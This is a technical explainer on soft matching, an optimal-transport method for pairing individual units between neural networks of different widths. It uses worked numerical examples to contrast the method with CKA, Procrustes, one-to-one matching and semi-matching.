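# Soft matching of neurons between networks of unequal width

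## Comparing two networks unit by unit

Soft matching is a method for finding which units of one neural network correspond to which units of another when the networks differ in size. A unit is anything that gives a single recorded response: an artificial neuron, a channel of a convolutional layer (the output of one small filter that slides across an image), or a voxel (a small block of brain tissue that a scanner measures as one point). Suppose two networks process the same 1,000 photographs, and the layer under study has 64 units in the first network and 512 in the second. Which of the 512 units, if any, respond to the photographs as a given one of the 64 does? *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a matching in which a unit may divide its weight among several units in the other network. The most popular measures of similarity between networks cannot answer this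 question because they are designed to disregard single units.

Whether units recur across separately trained networks matters to interpretability research, which tries to explain what the parts of a trained network do. An explanation of a recurring unit holds for more than one training run. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons that recur across models respond more selectively than the rest, and increasingly so in larger models, although their share of all neurons shrinks. Researchers have also returned to studying single neurons. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) estimates, from preliminary audits of one open language model, that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone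 and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

### Response matrices and tuning curves

M is the number of stimuli (here, photographs), and Nx and Ny are the widths of the two layers. The first network's responses form an M-by-Nx matrix X, and the second's form an M-by-Ny matrix Y. In the example, X is 1,000 by 64 and Y is 1,000 by 512. Each row holds the whole layer's responses to one photograph, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the photographs, which is called the unit's tuning curve. The term comes from neuroscience, where the classic example is Hubel and Wiesel's finding that neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex respond to edges at particular orientations.

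Two tuning curves can be compared once both networks have processed the same stimuli in the same order. The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is simple to compute after each unit's responses are centred and scaled to length 1. For example, suppose a unit's responses to four images are 2, 0, 1 and 1. Subtracting the mean, 1, gives 1, −1, 0, 0, and dividing by the Euclidean length of the result, √2, gives 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0. Once every column is normalised this way, the correlation between two units is the inner product of their columns, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The matrix XᵀY then contains every correlation between the two layers, 32,768 of them for widths of 64 and 512.

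### What a rotation changes and what it leaves alone

Each row of the same matrix gives one photograph's position in activation space, which has one axis for every unit. Rotating all the points about the origin changes their coordinates but preserves the distances between them. The table below shows this for two units and four photographs. Columns x₁ and x₂ are the original tuning curves. Columns y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2 are the tuning curves after a 45-degree rotation.

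| Image | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Unit x₁ separates image 1 from image 2 and responds equally to the other two. Neither rotated unit does this; y₁, for instance, responds equally to images 1 and 3. The correlation between x₁ and y₂ is −0.71, and the other three pairs have correlations of 0.71, so no unit has an exact counterpart. The distances between images are nevertheless the same in both networks. Images 1 and 2 are 1.41 apart, and images 1 and 3 are 1 apart.

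Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses only such distances. It lists the dissimilarity of every pair of stimuli in each network, then correlates the two lists. With Euclidean distances, the two networks in the table get a perfect score. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used a common variant in which the dissimilarity is one minus the correlation between two stimuli's responses across units. They class this variant as rotation-invariant too, but it is only approximately so, because the correlation involves subtracting each stimulus's mean over the units, and a rotation can change that mean.

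Centered kernel alignment (CKA) comes from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Its linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For the table, the entries of YᵀX are the four correlations, whose squares add up to 2. Each factor in the denominator is √2, and CKA is therefore 1. The general reason is that the numerator also measures the agreement between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which hold the inner products between stimuli. A rotation Q cancels out of those: (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

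The Procrustes distance achieves the same invariance differently. It is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. Rotating Y back by 45 degrees reproduces X exactly, so the distance is 0.

These measures ignore rotation by design. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that researchers often care more about the distances and angles between stimulus responses than about the tuning of individual neurons. Kornblith and colleagues also argued that if the random starting weights favour no direction, rotating the activations does not change the distribution of paths that training can take. They built their measure, linear CKA, to match layers between networks, and tested it on ten convolutional networks, each with ten layers, that differed only in their starting weights.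 For each layer of one network, they asked which layer of another was most similar. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, and linear regression 45.4%. A measure that ignores rotation can therefore pair layers well, but it is unsuitable for pairing units, because two networks can get a perfect score with tuning curves as different as those in the table.

Linear predictivity, which neuroscientists often use to compare networks with brains, is looser still. It fits each unit of one network as a weighted sum of all the units of the other and scores the fit. In the table x₁ = (y₁ − y₂)/√2, so the prediction is perfect. It would stay perfect if y₂ were multiplied by 100, or if y₁ and y₂ were mixed by any invertible linear map. An ordinary least-squares fit doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of the predicting network, so it doesn't depend on the identity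 of that network's units or the relative size of the directions in its activation space. In wide layers, even unrelated units can fit perfectly. Over only 500 photographs, a weighted sum of 512 tuning curves can usually reproduce any other tuning curve exactly, which is one reason to score the fit on held-out photographs. The result also depends on which network does the predicting, as Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*.

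### Why order is arbitrary and axes may not be

A measure meant for single units still has to ignore the order of the columns, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. If units 3 and 40 of a layer are swapped along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. Reordering is a special case of rotation and reflection, so the measures above ignore it too, but they also ignore other rotations and reflections. A unit-level measure should ignore reordering but no other rotation or reflection.

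The next layer's weights can absorb a swap of two units but generally not a rotation, because, as Khosla and Williams point out, the nonlinearity between the layers acts on each unit separately. The most common nonlinearity, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If two units receive the inputs 1 and −1, their outputs are 1 and 0. Applying the 45-degree rotation first changes the inputs to 0 and −1.41, so both outputs are 0, and no later weights can recover what the ReLU has removed. Swapping the two inputs instead gives the outputs 0 and 1, which need only a matching swap in the next layer.

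Khosla and Williams plotted the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, before and after a random rotation. Many of the original filters are recognisable edge detectors, but almost no trace of these remained after the rotation. Rotating the filters is equivalent to rotating the layer's activations before the nonlinearity, so CKA and the Procrustes distance treat the original and rotated filters as the same representation.

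Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give a reason to think that the choice of measure sometimes matters less than this example suggests. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift maps the activations of one onto those of the other, and strongly aligned if the individual axes match up to rescaling. They proved that if two adjacent layers are exactly weakly aligned, the axes of the earlier layer must match wherever the task makes real use of a unit's nonlinearity. This is because a ReLU that the task uses leaves a kink in the next layer's responses that no invertible linear map can remove. The strength of the guarantee depends on the task and the width. If the task requires 64 such axes and the layer has 512, the theorem guarantees a match for only one unit in eight. Real networks are also almost never exactly aligned. The paper includes approximate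 versions of the result, but determining how closely the units of two trained networks agree still requires a measure that is sensitive to individual units.

### The one-to-one matching distance

For two layers of the same width N, such a measure needs only a small change to the Procrustes distance. Instead of all rotations and reflections, the alignment may use reorderings alone:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YP‖, over all permutation matrices P.

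A permutation matrix is a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column. Multiplying Y by it reorders the columns of Y. Khosla and Williams call this distance the one-to-one matching distance. Williams and colleagues included it in a general framework of metrics, which are distances that are the same in both directions and obey the triangle inequality.

The squared distance is a sum over matched pairs. When the columns have length 1, a pair with correlation r contributes 2 − 2r, so the pairing with the smallest distance also has the highest average correlation. In the two-unit example, matching x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂ gives a sum of 0.586 + 0.586 ≈ 1.17. The other pairing gives 3.414 + 0.586 = 4. The distance is therefore √1.17, or about 1.08, while the Procrustes distance between the same two networks is 0.

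Finding the best pairing of units is a linear assignment problem, like assigning N workers to N jobs at the lowest total cost. Standard algorithms solve it exactly in a time that grows with N³, whereas trying every pairing is infeasible because 64 units allow about 10⁸⁹ of them. The supplement to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* refers to a routine for this in SciPy, a Python library.

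Khosla and Williams explain the shortcut by letting P contain any non-negative numbers, provided that each row and each column adds up to 1, so that a unit may be split among several partners. The total cost is a linear function of these numbers, so it always reaches its minimum at a corner of the permitted region. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem states that the corners are exactly the permutation matrices. With two units, every permitted table puts some weight t on the first pairing and 1 − t on the second. The cost is 1.17t + 4(1 − t), which is lowest at t = 1. Splitting units never lowers the cost below that of the best strict pairing, so a linear-programming solver can search the larger set and still return a strict pairing.

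None of this works when the networks differ in width. If one has 64 units and the other has 512, X and YP have different numbers of columns, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Allowing fractional matches does not help if each row and column must still sum to 1. The entries of a 64-by-512 table would then have to total 64 when added by rows and 512 when added by columns, which is impossible because both totals count the same entries.

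Williams and colleagues first brought both networks to the same width, using principal component analysis or zero-padding. Neither method suits a comparison of single units. Principal component analysis replaces the units with mixtures of units that lie along the directions of greatest variance. Zero-padding adds 448 silent units to the smaller network. If all the real tuning curves have length 1, each silent unit adds 1 to the squared distance, whichever unit it is matched with. The distance is √448, or 21.2, when all 64 real units have perfect partners, and √576, or 24, when none of them correlates with its partner, so most of the distance reflects the difference in width. Soft matching instead keeps the fractional table and changes the sums so that both networks have the same total weight.

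## Where one-to-one matching fails between two AlexNets

Strict pairing can also fail when two networks have the same width. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made the first systematic attempt to pair the units of separately trained networks, and found many units without a good partner. They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random starting weights. All four classified between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation images correctly, so any differences between their units hardly affected accuracy.

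Most of the published results compare two of the copies, Net1 and Net2, in the five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. A unit here is a channel, which responds at many positions in each image (55 by 55 in conv1), so its tuning curve covers positions as well as images. Li and colleagues compared tuning curves by correlation, which ignores scale, because the average activations of units in the same layer differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. When they instead used mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same.

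### Two ways of choosing partners

For each layer, Li and colleagues calculated the correlation between every unit in Net1 and every unit in Net2, then paired the units in two ways. One-to-one matching gave each unit a different partner and maximized the total correlation. Semi-matching paired each Net1 unit with its most correlated Net2 unit, even if other Net1 units had the same partner. Because semi-matching has fewer constraints, its total correlation is never lower than that of one-to-one matching.

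In conv1, the semi-matching correlations ran from near 1 down to about 0.3. The best pairs were almost identical filters. For most units, especially those with high correlations, the two methods chose the same partner. The deeper layers matched much less well, as the share of Net1's units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 shows:

| Layer | Units | No partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% |
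| conv2 | 256 | 37% |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a low standard, because a partner that meets it accounts for only a quarter of the variance in a unit's responses. Only about 30 of the 384 units in conv4 had such a partner. Li and colleagues describe conv1 and conv5 as the best-matched layers, which seems inconsistent with these figures, because conv5 did worse than conv2 and conv3.

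### Six filters against five

Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggested that the networks might use different numbers of units for the same purpose. For example, Net1 might use six filters to span a subspace of human faces (all the responses that weighted sums of those filters can produce), while Net2 spans the same subspace with five. One-to-one matching can pair five of Net1's filters with their nearest counterparts, but it must pair the sixth with a leftover unit that may have almost nothing to do with faces.

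A smaller example with invented correlations shows the effect. Network A has two face units (a₁ and a₂) and an edge unit (a₃). Network B has a face unit (b₁), an edge unit (b₂), and a colour unit (b₃).

| | b₁ (face) | b₂ (edge) | b₃ (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (face) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| a₂ (face) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| a₃ (edge) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The best one-to-one matching pairs a₁ with b₁, a₃ with b₂, and a₂ with b₃, for an average correlation of 0.63. It matches a₂, the second face unit, with b₃, the colour unit, at a correlation of 0.1, although a₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with b₁. Anyone who looked only at the pairs would conclude that a₂ has no counterpart in network B.

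Semi-matching avoids this by letting both face units have b₁. Khosla and Williams turned the idea into a score, the average correlation between each unit of X and its best partner in Y:

s(X, Y) = (1/Nx) · Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ,

where xᵢ and yⱼ are normalised tuning curves. From A to B, the score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.87. From B to A, the maxima come from the columns instead of the rows, and the score is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.73. The score is asymmetric because the colour unit counts only in the second direction. From A to B no unit chooses it, so replacing it with noise would leave the score at 0.87. In the extreme case, every unit of A could be a copy of b₁, and the score from A to B would be 1 whatever the rest of B did. Averaging the two directions gives a symmetric score, here 0.80, but it does not stop units from sharing partners. The score also tends to favour wide networks, which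 offer more candidates for each maximum.

The choice between the two methods does not always matter. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares two sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of rarely active features. It reports that about 42% of the features were shared, whichever method was used.

### Predicting one unit from a few others

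If five filters span the same subspace as six, some weighted sum of the five reproduces each of the six. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit of one network from a small number of units in the other. They used LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. It looks for the weight matrix W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ · Σᵢⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|.

With λ = 0 this is ordinary regression, which may use every unit of X. Raising λ pushes more weights to zero. Each column of the resulting table lists the few units of X that predict one unit of Y, and their weights. These weights can be negative, and a unit of X can help predict any number of units in Y.

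In conv1, the average prediction error was 0.170 without a penalty and 0.172 with λ = 0.001, even though this penalty made most of the weights zero. A somewhat stronger penalty raised the error to 0.235 and left an average of 4.7 units predicting each unit. In conv2, λ = 0.001 left an average of 2.5 units predicting each unit and raised the error from 0.372 to 0.392. Li and colleagues concluded that some features in the first two layers belong to a single unit that recurs in the other network, while others are spread over a few units.

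The evidence for conv2 is weaker than the small number of units suggests. Its error of 0.392 is not far below the error of about 0.5 that every layer had at the strongest penalty, which should leave the map with little to predict from. The errors in conv3 to conv5 were between 0.434 and 0.484 even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the regression had failed. There is some sign that the regression failed, because in conv5 a penalty of 0.001 lowered the error from 0.484 to 0.436. The unpenalised regression could have used the same weights, so it had probably not reached its best solution.

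### Grouping units from both networks

Regression uses one network to predict the other. Li and colleagues also tried spectral clustering, which treats the two networks alike and sorts all their units into groups. They built a graph whose nodes were the units of both networks (192 for conv1). They linked any two units, from the same network or different ones, if their correlation exceeded a threshold, and weighted the link by that correlation.

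The next step gives each unit a position such that strongly linked units lie close together. If wⱼₖ is the weight of the link between units j and k, and each unit j receives a number vⱼ, the quantity to keep small is

½ · Σⱼₖ wⱼₖ (vⱼ − vₖ)² = vᵀLv.

L, the graph's Laplacian matrix, is a diagonal matrix of each unit's total link weight minus the matrix of link weights. Each unit's coordinates are its entries in the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. The standard k-means algorithm then divides the units into groups by position. Li and colleagues started with 40 groups for conv1 and 100 for each of the other layers, and split the largest groups further.

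In conv1, some groups combined edge filters of the same orientation from both networks. One conv2 group contained four units from Net1 and three from Net2, all of which responded to green objects. The six-against-five hypothesis assumes this kind of imbalance, but a few illustrative groups can't show how often it explains a bad match. Other groups contained units from only one network. Unlike a matching, the output does not specify how strongly each of the four green units in Net1 corresponds to each of the three in Net2. Li and colleagues left networks with layers of different sizes to future work.

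### Later tests on image classifiers

John Hopcroft, who co-wrote *Convergent Learning*, later helped develop a stricter definition of matching in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which called the earlier methods for groups of units heuristic. Under the new definition, two sets of units match if every tuning curve in each set lies within a relative distance ε of the subspace that the other set spans. The sets can differ in size, so six filters match five if both sets span the same subspace. In VGG and ResNet image classifiers, the researchers found very low similarity in most convolutional layers and almost no matches between single units or small groups.

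This result depends heavily on what counts as close. For two centred tuning curves with a correlation of r, the relative distance is √(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.44, so a pair that Li and colleagues would have counted as a good match fails if ε is below 0.44. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks really differed or their own measure was unsuitable.

In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 classifiers from different random starts, on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. For each image, they recorded every channel's response at the centre of its map. They aligned corresponding layers by linear regression, a Procrustes rotation and one-to-one matching, and compared these methods by the correlation between the aligned responses, measured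 with five-fold cross-validation. For layers of different widths, they replaced one-to-one matching with soft matching.

Regression did only slightly better than rotation, and one-to-one matching scored lower than both. All three scores fell with depth. Li and colleagues had asked whether units fail to pair because one network's activation space is a rotated version of the other's. For these classifiers, a rotation aligns most of what any linear map can.

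The rotation is not arbitrary, however. Kapoor and colleagues applied a random rotation to one network of each pair and repeated the one-to-one matching. If single units had no special role, the score should have stayed the same. The table gives the lowest and highest scores over the convolutional layers of the ImageNet networks:

| Network | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
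| ResNet18 | 0.202 to 0.721 | 0.154 to 0.581 |
| ResNet50 | 0.225 to 0.791 | 0.143 to 0.739 |
| VGG16 | 0.288 to 0.746 | 0.181 to 0.599 |
| VGG19 | 0.292 to 0.799 | 0.171 to 0.562 |

The original units of ResNet18 scored between 10% and 202% higher than the rotated ones, depending on the layer. (Kapoor and colleagues call these figures drops, but a drop can't exceed 100%, so they appear to be relative to the rotated score.) The effect was smaller on CIFAR-100, where at least one ResNet50 layer scored about 3% higher after rotation. It disappeared in vision transformers, for which they compared the vector that summarises the whole image. They suggest the difference comes partly from ReLUs, which the convolutional networks use and the transformers do not.

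The rotated scores also show that a high correlation proves little by itself. One ResNet50 layer scored 0.739 after a random rotation had turned its units into arbitrary mixtures of channels. Li and colleagues had no such baseline, so their figures show how many units have a correlated partner but not how many of those partners a random mixture could have equalled.

### The same question in language models

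In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models with different random starts. They found each neuron's best correlation in each of the other models, as semi-matching does, and subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with an approximately rotated version of the other model's neurons. They called a neuron universal if its average excess over this baseline was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) met this threshold in GPT2-medium, compared with 4.16% in GPT2-small.

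Such shares depend strongly on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar measure to GPT2-small models during training. At 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6. Universal neurons had become slightly more common since 100,000 steps, when 4.74% passed 0.5.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, studied the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and updates. They chose each unit's best partner on one set of sentences and measured the correlation on another, so that chance matches would not inflate the score. They compared one model with 12 others and averaged the two directions. The mean correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation.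 The gap was small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs. A rotation fitted to maximise the score did far better than the original units, so most of the alignable structure did not lie along single units.

This effect develops at a different point in training than rotation-invariant similarity. In image classifiers, Kapoor and colleagues found that most of the Procrustes alignment appeared within the first epoch, or pass through the training data. In Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, it peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (word fragments), then levelled off or declined slightly. De Varda and colleagues, also studying Pythia models, found that the gap between original and rotated units grew from an average of 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end, rising most after about 60 billion tokens. The distances between sentences thus seem to become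 similar across Pythia models well before individual units line up, and even then the units line up only weakly.

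## Soft matching worked out on networks of three, three and six units

Khosla and Williams wanted a measure that handles unequal widths, unlike one-to-one matching, and limits how far units can share partners, unlike semi-matching. Their 2023 paper appeared in the proceedings of the UniReps workshop the following year.

### Why splitting changes nothing at equal width

For a strict pairing P, the squared distance ‖X − YP‖² equals a sum over pairs,

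Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²,

where Pᵢⱼ is 1 if xᵢ and yⱼ are partners and 0 otherwise. The two expressions differ once P may contain fractions. Suppose y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated and x = (y₁ + y₂)/√2, so that x has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. If x divides its weight equally between the two, the first expression compares x with the average of y₁ and y₂ and gives a cost of only 0.09. The sum over pairs charges for each half separately and gives 0.59, the same as if x had a single partner. Khosla and Williams relaxed the sum over pairs, so their method gives no credit for a blend of units that resembles x better than the units themselves do.

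Mathematicians call a fractional table whose rows and columns each add up to 1 a doubly stochastic matrix. Here is one for networks A and B from the face-unit example, in which the best one-to-one matching had an average correlation of 0.63:

| | b₁ (face) | b₂ (edge) | b₃ (colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ (face) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a₂ (face) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| a₃ (edge) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

This table is a weighted average of three strict pairings. The pairing a₁–b₁, a₂–b₂, a₃–b₃ has weight 0.2 and an average correlation of 0.43. The pairing a₁–b₂, a₂–b₁, a₃–b₃ has weight 0.5 and also averages 0.43. The best pairing, a₁–b₁, a₂–b₃, a₃–b₂, has weight 0.3 and averages 0.63. The table therefore scores 0.2 × 0.43 + 0.5 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.49.

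By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of strict pairings. An average can't exceed its largest term, so a split table can at best tie with the best strict pairing, and only when several pairings are tied for best.

When the widths are equal, soft matching reduces to one-to-one matching, so it still pairs the second face unit, a₂, with the colour unit. It also doesn't solve the problem of six filters against five that Li and colleagues suspected in their AlexNets, which all had the same layer widths.

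### Equal mass for unequal widths

For layers of different widths, Khosla and Williams gave each network a total mass of 1 and divided it equally among its units. Each row of the table then adds up to 1/Nx, and each column to 1/Ny.

They explain the new constraints with warehouses. Suppose 64 warehouses each hold eight tonnes of material, and 512 others each need one tonne. Each sender must split its stock among at least eight receivers, and a receiver may get its tonne from one sender or several. The cost of moving a tonne depends on the two locations, and the aim is to empty every sender and fill every receiver as cheaply as possible. In *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018), Peyré and Cuturi trace the idea of dividing a source's mass this way to a 1942 paper by Kantorovich.

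For neural networks, the locations are tuning curves and the cost is the squared distance between them. The soft matching distance is

d(X, Y) = √( min Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² ),

where the minimum is over all non-negative tables P with the required row and column sums. The table that achieves it is the transport plan. The soft matching score uses the same set of tables, but maximises the correlation between matched units:

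s(X, Y) = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ.

One plan solves both problems. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² = ‖xᵢ‖² + ‖yⱼ‖² − 2xᵢᵀyⱼ.

Each xᵢ carries mass 1/Nx wherever that mass goes, so the first term always contributes the average squared length of X's tuning curves. The second term likewise contributes the average for Y. Only the third term depends on the plan, and making the cost small means making the average inner product large. If every tuning curve has length 1, the two results are tied together by

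d² = 2 − 2s.

The argument also holds for raw activations, but their inner product is no longer a correlation, and units with large responses dominate the result.

Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, interpret the plan as a table of probabilities, where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of drawing the pair xᵢ and yⱼ at random. Every unit of X is equally likely to be drawn, and so is every unit of Y. The score is the expected correlation between the two units drawn.

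Khosla and Williams describe the score as normalised between zero and one, which is true when tuning curves are never negative. Centred tuning curves, however, can correlate negatively. For example, two one-unit networks with a correlation of −1 have a score of −1.

When both networks have N units, the best plan is a permutation matrix divided by N, so the soft matching distance is the one-to-one matching distance divided by √N. The two-unit networks related by a 45-degree rotation have a one-to-one distance of 1.08, so their soft matching distance is 0.77. Dividing by √N turns a total over units into an average, which keeps the distance from growing just because a layer is wide.

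### Networks as clouds of points

The distance has a second description, from which several of its properties follow directly. Activation space has one axis per unit and one point per photograph. Khosla and Williams instead used a space with one axis per photograph and one point per unit. A layer of 64 units becomes a cloud of 64 points, each with mass 1/64. A layer of 512 units becomes a cloud of 512 points, each with mass 1/512, in the same space, because both networks processed the same photographs. The soft matching distance is the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two clouds, a standard distance between probability distributions. The 2 refers to the squared cost, whose square root is the final distance.

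The 2-Wasserstein distance is symmetric, because swapping a plan's rows and columns gives a plan for the opposite direction with the same transport cost. It also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from X to Y is never greater than the distance from X to Z plus the distance from Z to Y. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* explains that this is useful for comparing many networks at once, because clustering algorithms assume that two networks close to a third can't be very far from each other. Their results can mislead if the measure violates that assumption.

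### A wide network that contains two unrelated ones

Khosla and Williams built a small example in which other unit-level scores break this rule. Networks X and Y have three units each, and no unit in X is correlated with any unit in Y. Network Z has six units, which are copies of the units in X and Y.

Twelve images are enough to make this concrete. Each of the six distinct tuning curves is 0.71 for one image, −0.71 for another and 0 for the rest, and no two of them respond to the same image. Every curve then has a mean of 0 and a length of 1, and every correlation between two different curves is exactly 0. X has the first three curves, Y has the other three, and Z has all six in the same order. (Khosla and Williams drew smooth bumps over a one-dimensional range of stimuli and scaled them to length 1 without centring them. Centring bumps that don't overlap would make their correlations slightly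 negative.)

Every unit in X and Y has an exact copy in Z, so semi-matching from either network to Z scores 1. Semi-matching from X to Y scores 0. Anyone who read these scores as ordinary similarities would conclude that X and Y both match Z perfectly but have nothing in common.

Forbidding shared partners doesn't help. Rectangular assignment, the natural extension of one-to-one matching to unequal widths, gives each unit of the narrower network its own partner in the wider one and ignores the units left over. Its score is

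s(X, Y) = (1/Nx) · max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢᵀyⱼ,

where every entry of P is 0 or 1, each row adds up to 1 and each column adds up to at most 1. It works in one direction only, since a wider network can't give each of its units a separate partner in a narrower one. In the example its three scores are the same as those of semi-matching.

Soft matching has to use all of Z. Each unit of X has mass 1/3, but each unit of Z can take only 1/6. The copy of x₁ therefore absorbs half of x₁'s mass, and the other half has to go to a unit that has nothing to do with x₁. One of the best plans is:

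| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | z₄ | z₅ | z₆ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The entries for z₁, z₂ and z₃ have a correlation of 1 and those for z₄, z₅ and z₆ have a correlation of 0, so the score is 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. The right half of the table is arbitrary, because sending x₁'s spare mass to z₅ instead of z₄, and x₂'s to z₄, gives the same score. A nonzero entry therefore doesn't by itself show that two units are related.

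All three scores maximise the average correlation over a table in which each unit of the first network has mass 1/Nx. They differ in how much mass each unit of the second network receives:

| Score | Mass received by each unit of the second network | X to Z | Y to Z | X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-matching | Any amount | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rectangular assignment | At most 1/Nx | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soft matching | Exactly 1/Ny | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

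If the second network is at least as wide as the first, each constraint is stricter than the one above it. The soft matching score is therefore never higher than the rectangular assignment score, which is never higher than the semi-matching score. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) describes soft matching as a symmetric generalisation of semi-matching. Because soft matching is symmetric, its score can't exceed the semi-matching score in either direction. From Z to X, only three of Z's six units have a copy, so semi-matching scores 0.5, the same as soft matching.

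Thobani and colleagues also used the plan to predict each unit's responses. They fit a simple regression to the target unit from each unit that sends it mass, then averaged the predictions in proportion to the mass sent. When Z predicts X, half of the prediction for x₁ comes from its exact copy in Z and half from an unrelated unit, which can predict only x₁'s mean. The averaged prediction therefore varies with x₁ at half the amplitude and explains 75% of its variance. Linear regression would have put all the weight on the copy.

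### Checking the triangle inequality

The formula d² = 2 − 2s gives distances of 1 from X to Z, 1 from Z to Y, and √2 (about 1.41) from X to Y. The route through Z has length 2, which is longer than the direct distance, so these distances satisfy the triangle inequality. With the semi-matching scores, the same formula gives 0, 0 and 1.41, which violates the inequality because the route through Z has length 0.

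Peyré and Cuturi prove the inequality for the general case by joining two plans end to end. In the table above, x₁ sends half its mass to z₁ and half to z₄, which is a copy of y₁. A best plan from Z to Y can send all the mass of both z₁ and z₄ to y₁. Joined, the two plans form a valid plan from X to Y that sends all of x₁'s mass to y₁ and does the same for the other two pairs. The joined plan may not be the best plan from X to Y, but the best plan's root-mean-square distance can't be larger. For each share of mass, the direct step from X to Y is no longer than the two steps through Z. Minkowski's inequality, the triangle inequality for root-mean-square averages, extends this to the whole plan.

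The triangle inequality gives a strong guarantee only for networks that match closely. If X and Y both score s with Z, they score at least 4s − 3 with each other. Two scores of 0.9 therefore guarantee 0.6, but two scores of 0.75 guarantee only 0, and lower scores guarantee nothing useful. The best VGG19 layer in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* scores 0.799, and two matches at that level would guarantee only about 0.2.

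### What a distance of zero means

A different six-unit network, W, contains every unit of X twice. The widths are the same as for X and Z, but no mass has to go to an unrelated unit. Each unit of X sends 1/6 to each of its two copies, with which it has a correlation of 1, so the score is 1 and the distance is 0.

Treating X and W as identical makes sense because the duplication need not change what the network computes. If each copy has the original's incoming weights and half of its outgoing weights, the next layer receives the same input as before.

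Soft matching is a Wasserstein distance, so it is zero exactly when two layers contain the same distinct tuning curves in the same proportions. The number of units doesn't matter, so X, W and a nine-unit network with three copies of each unit in X are all at distance zero from one another. Duplicating x₁ alone would change the proportions and make the distance positive. Semi-matching would still score 1 in both directions, because each unit would still have an exact copy in the other network.

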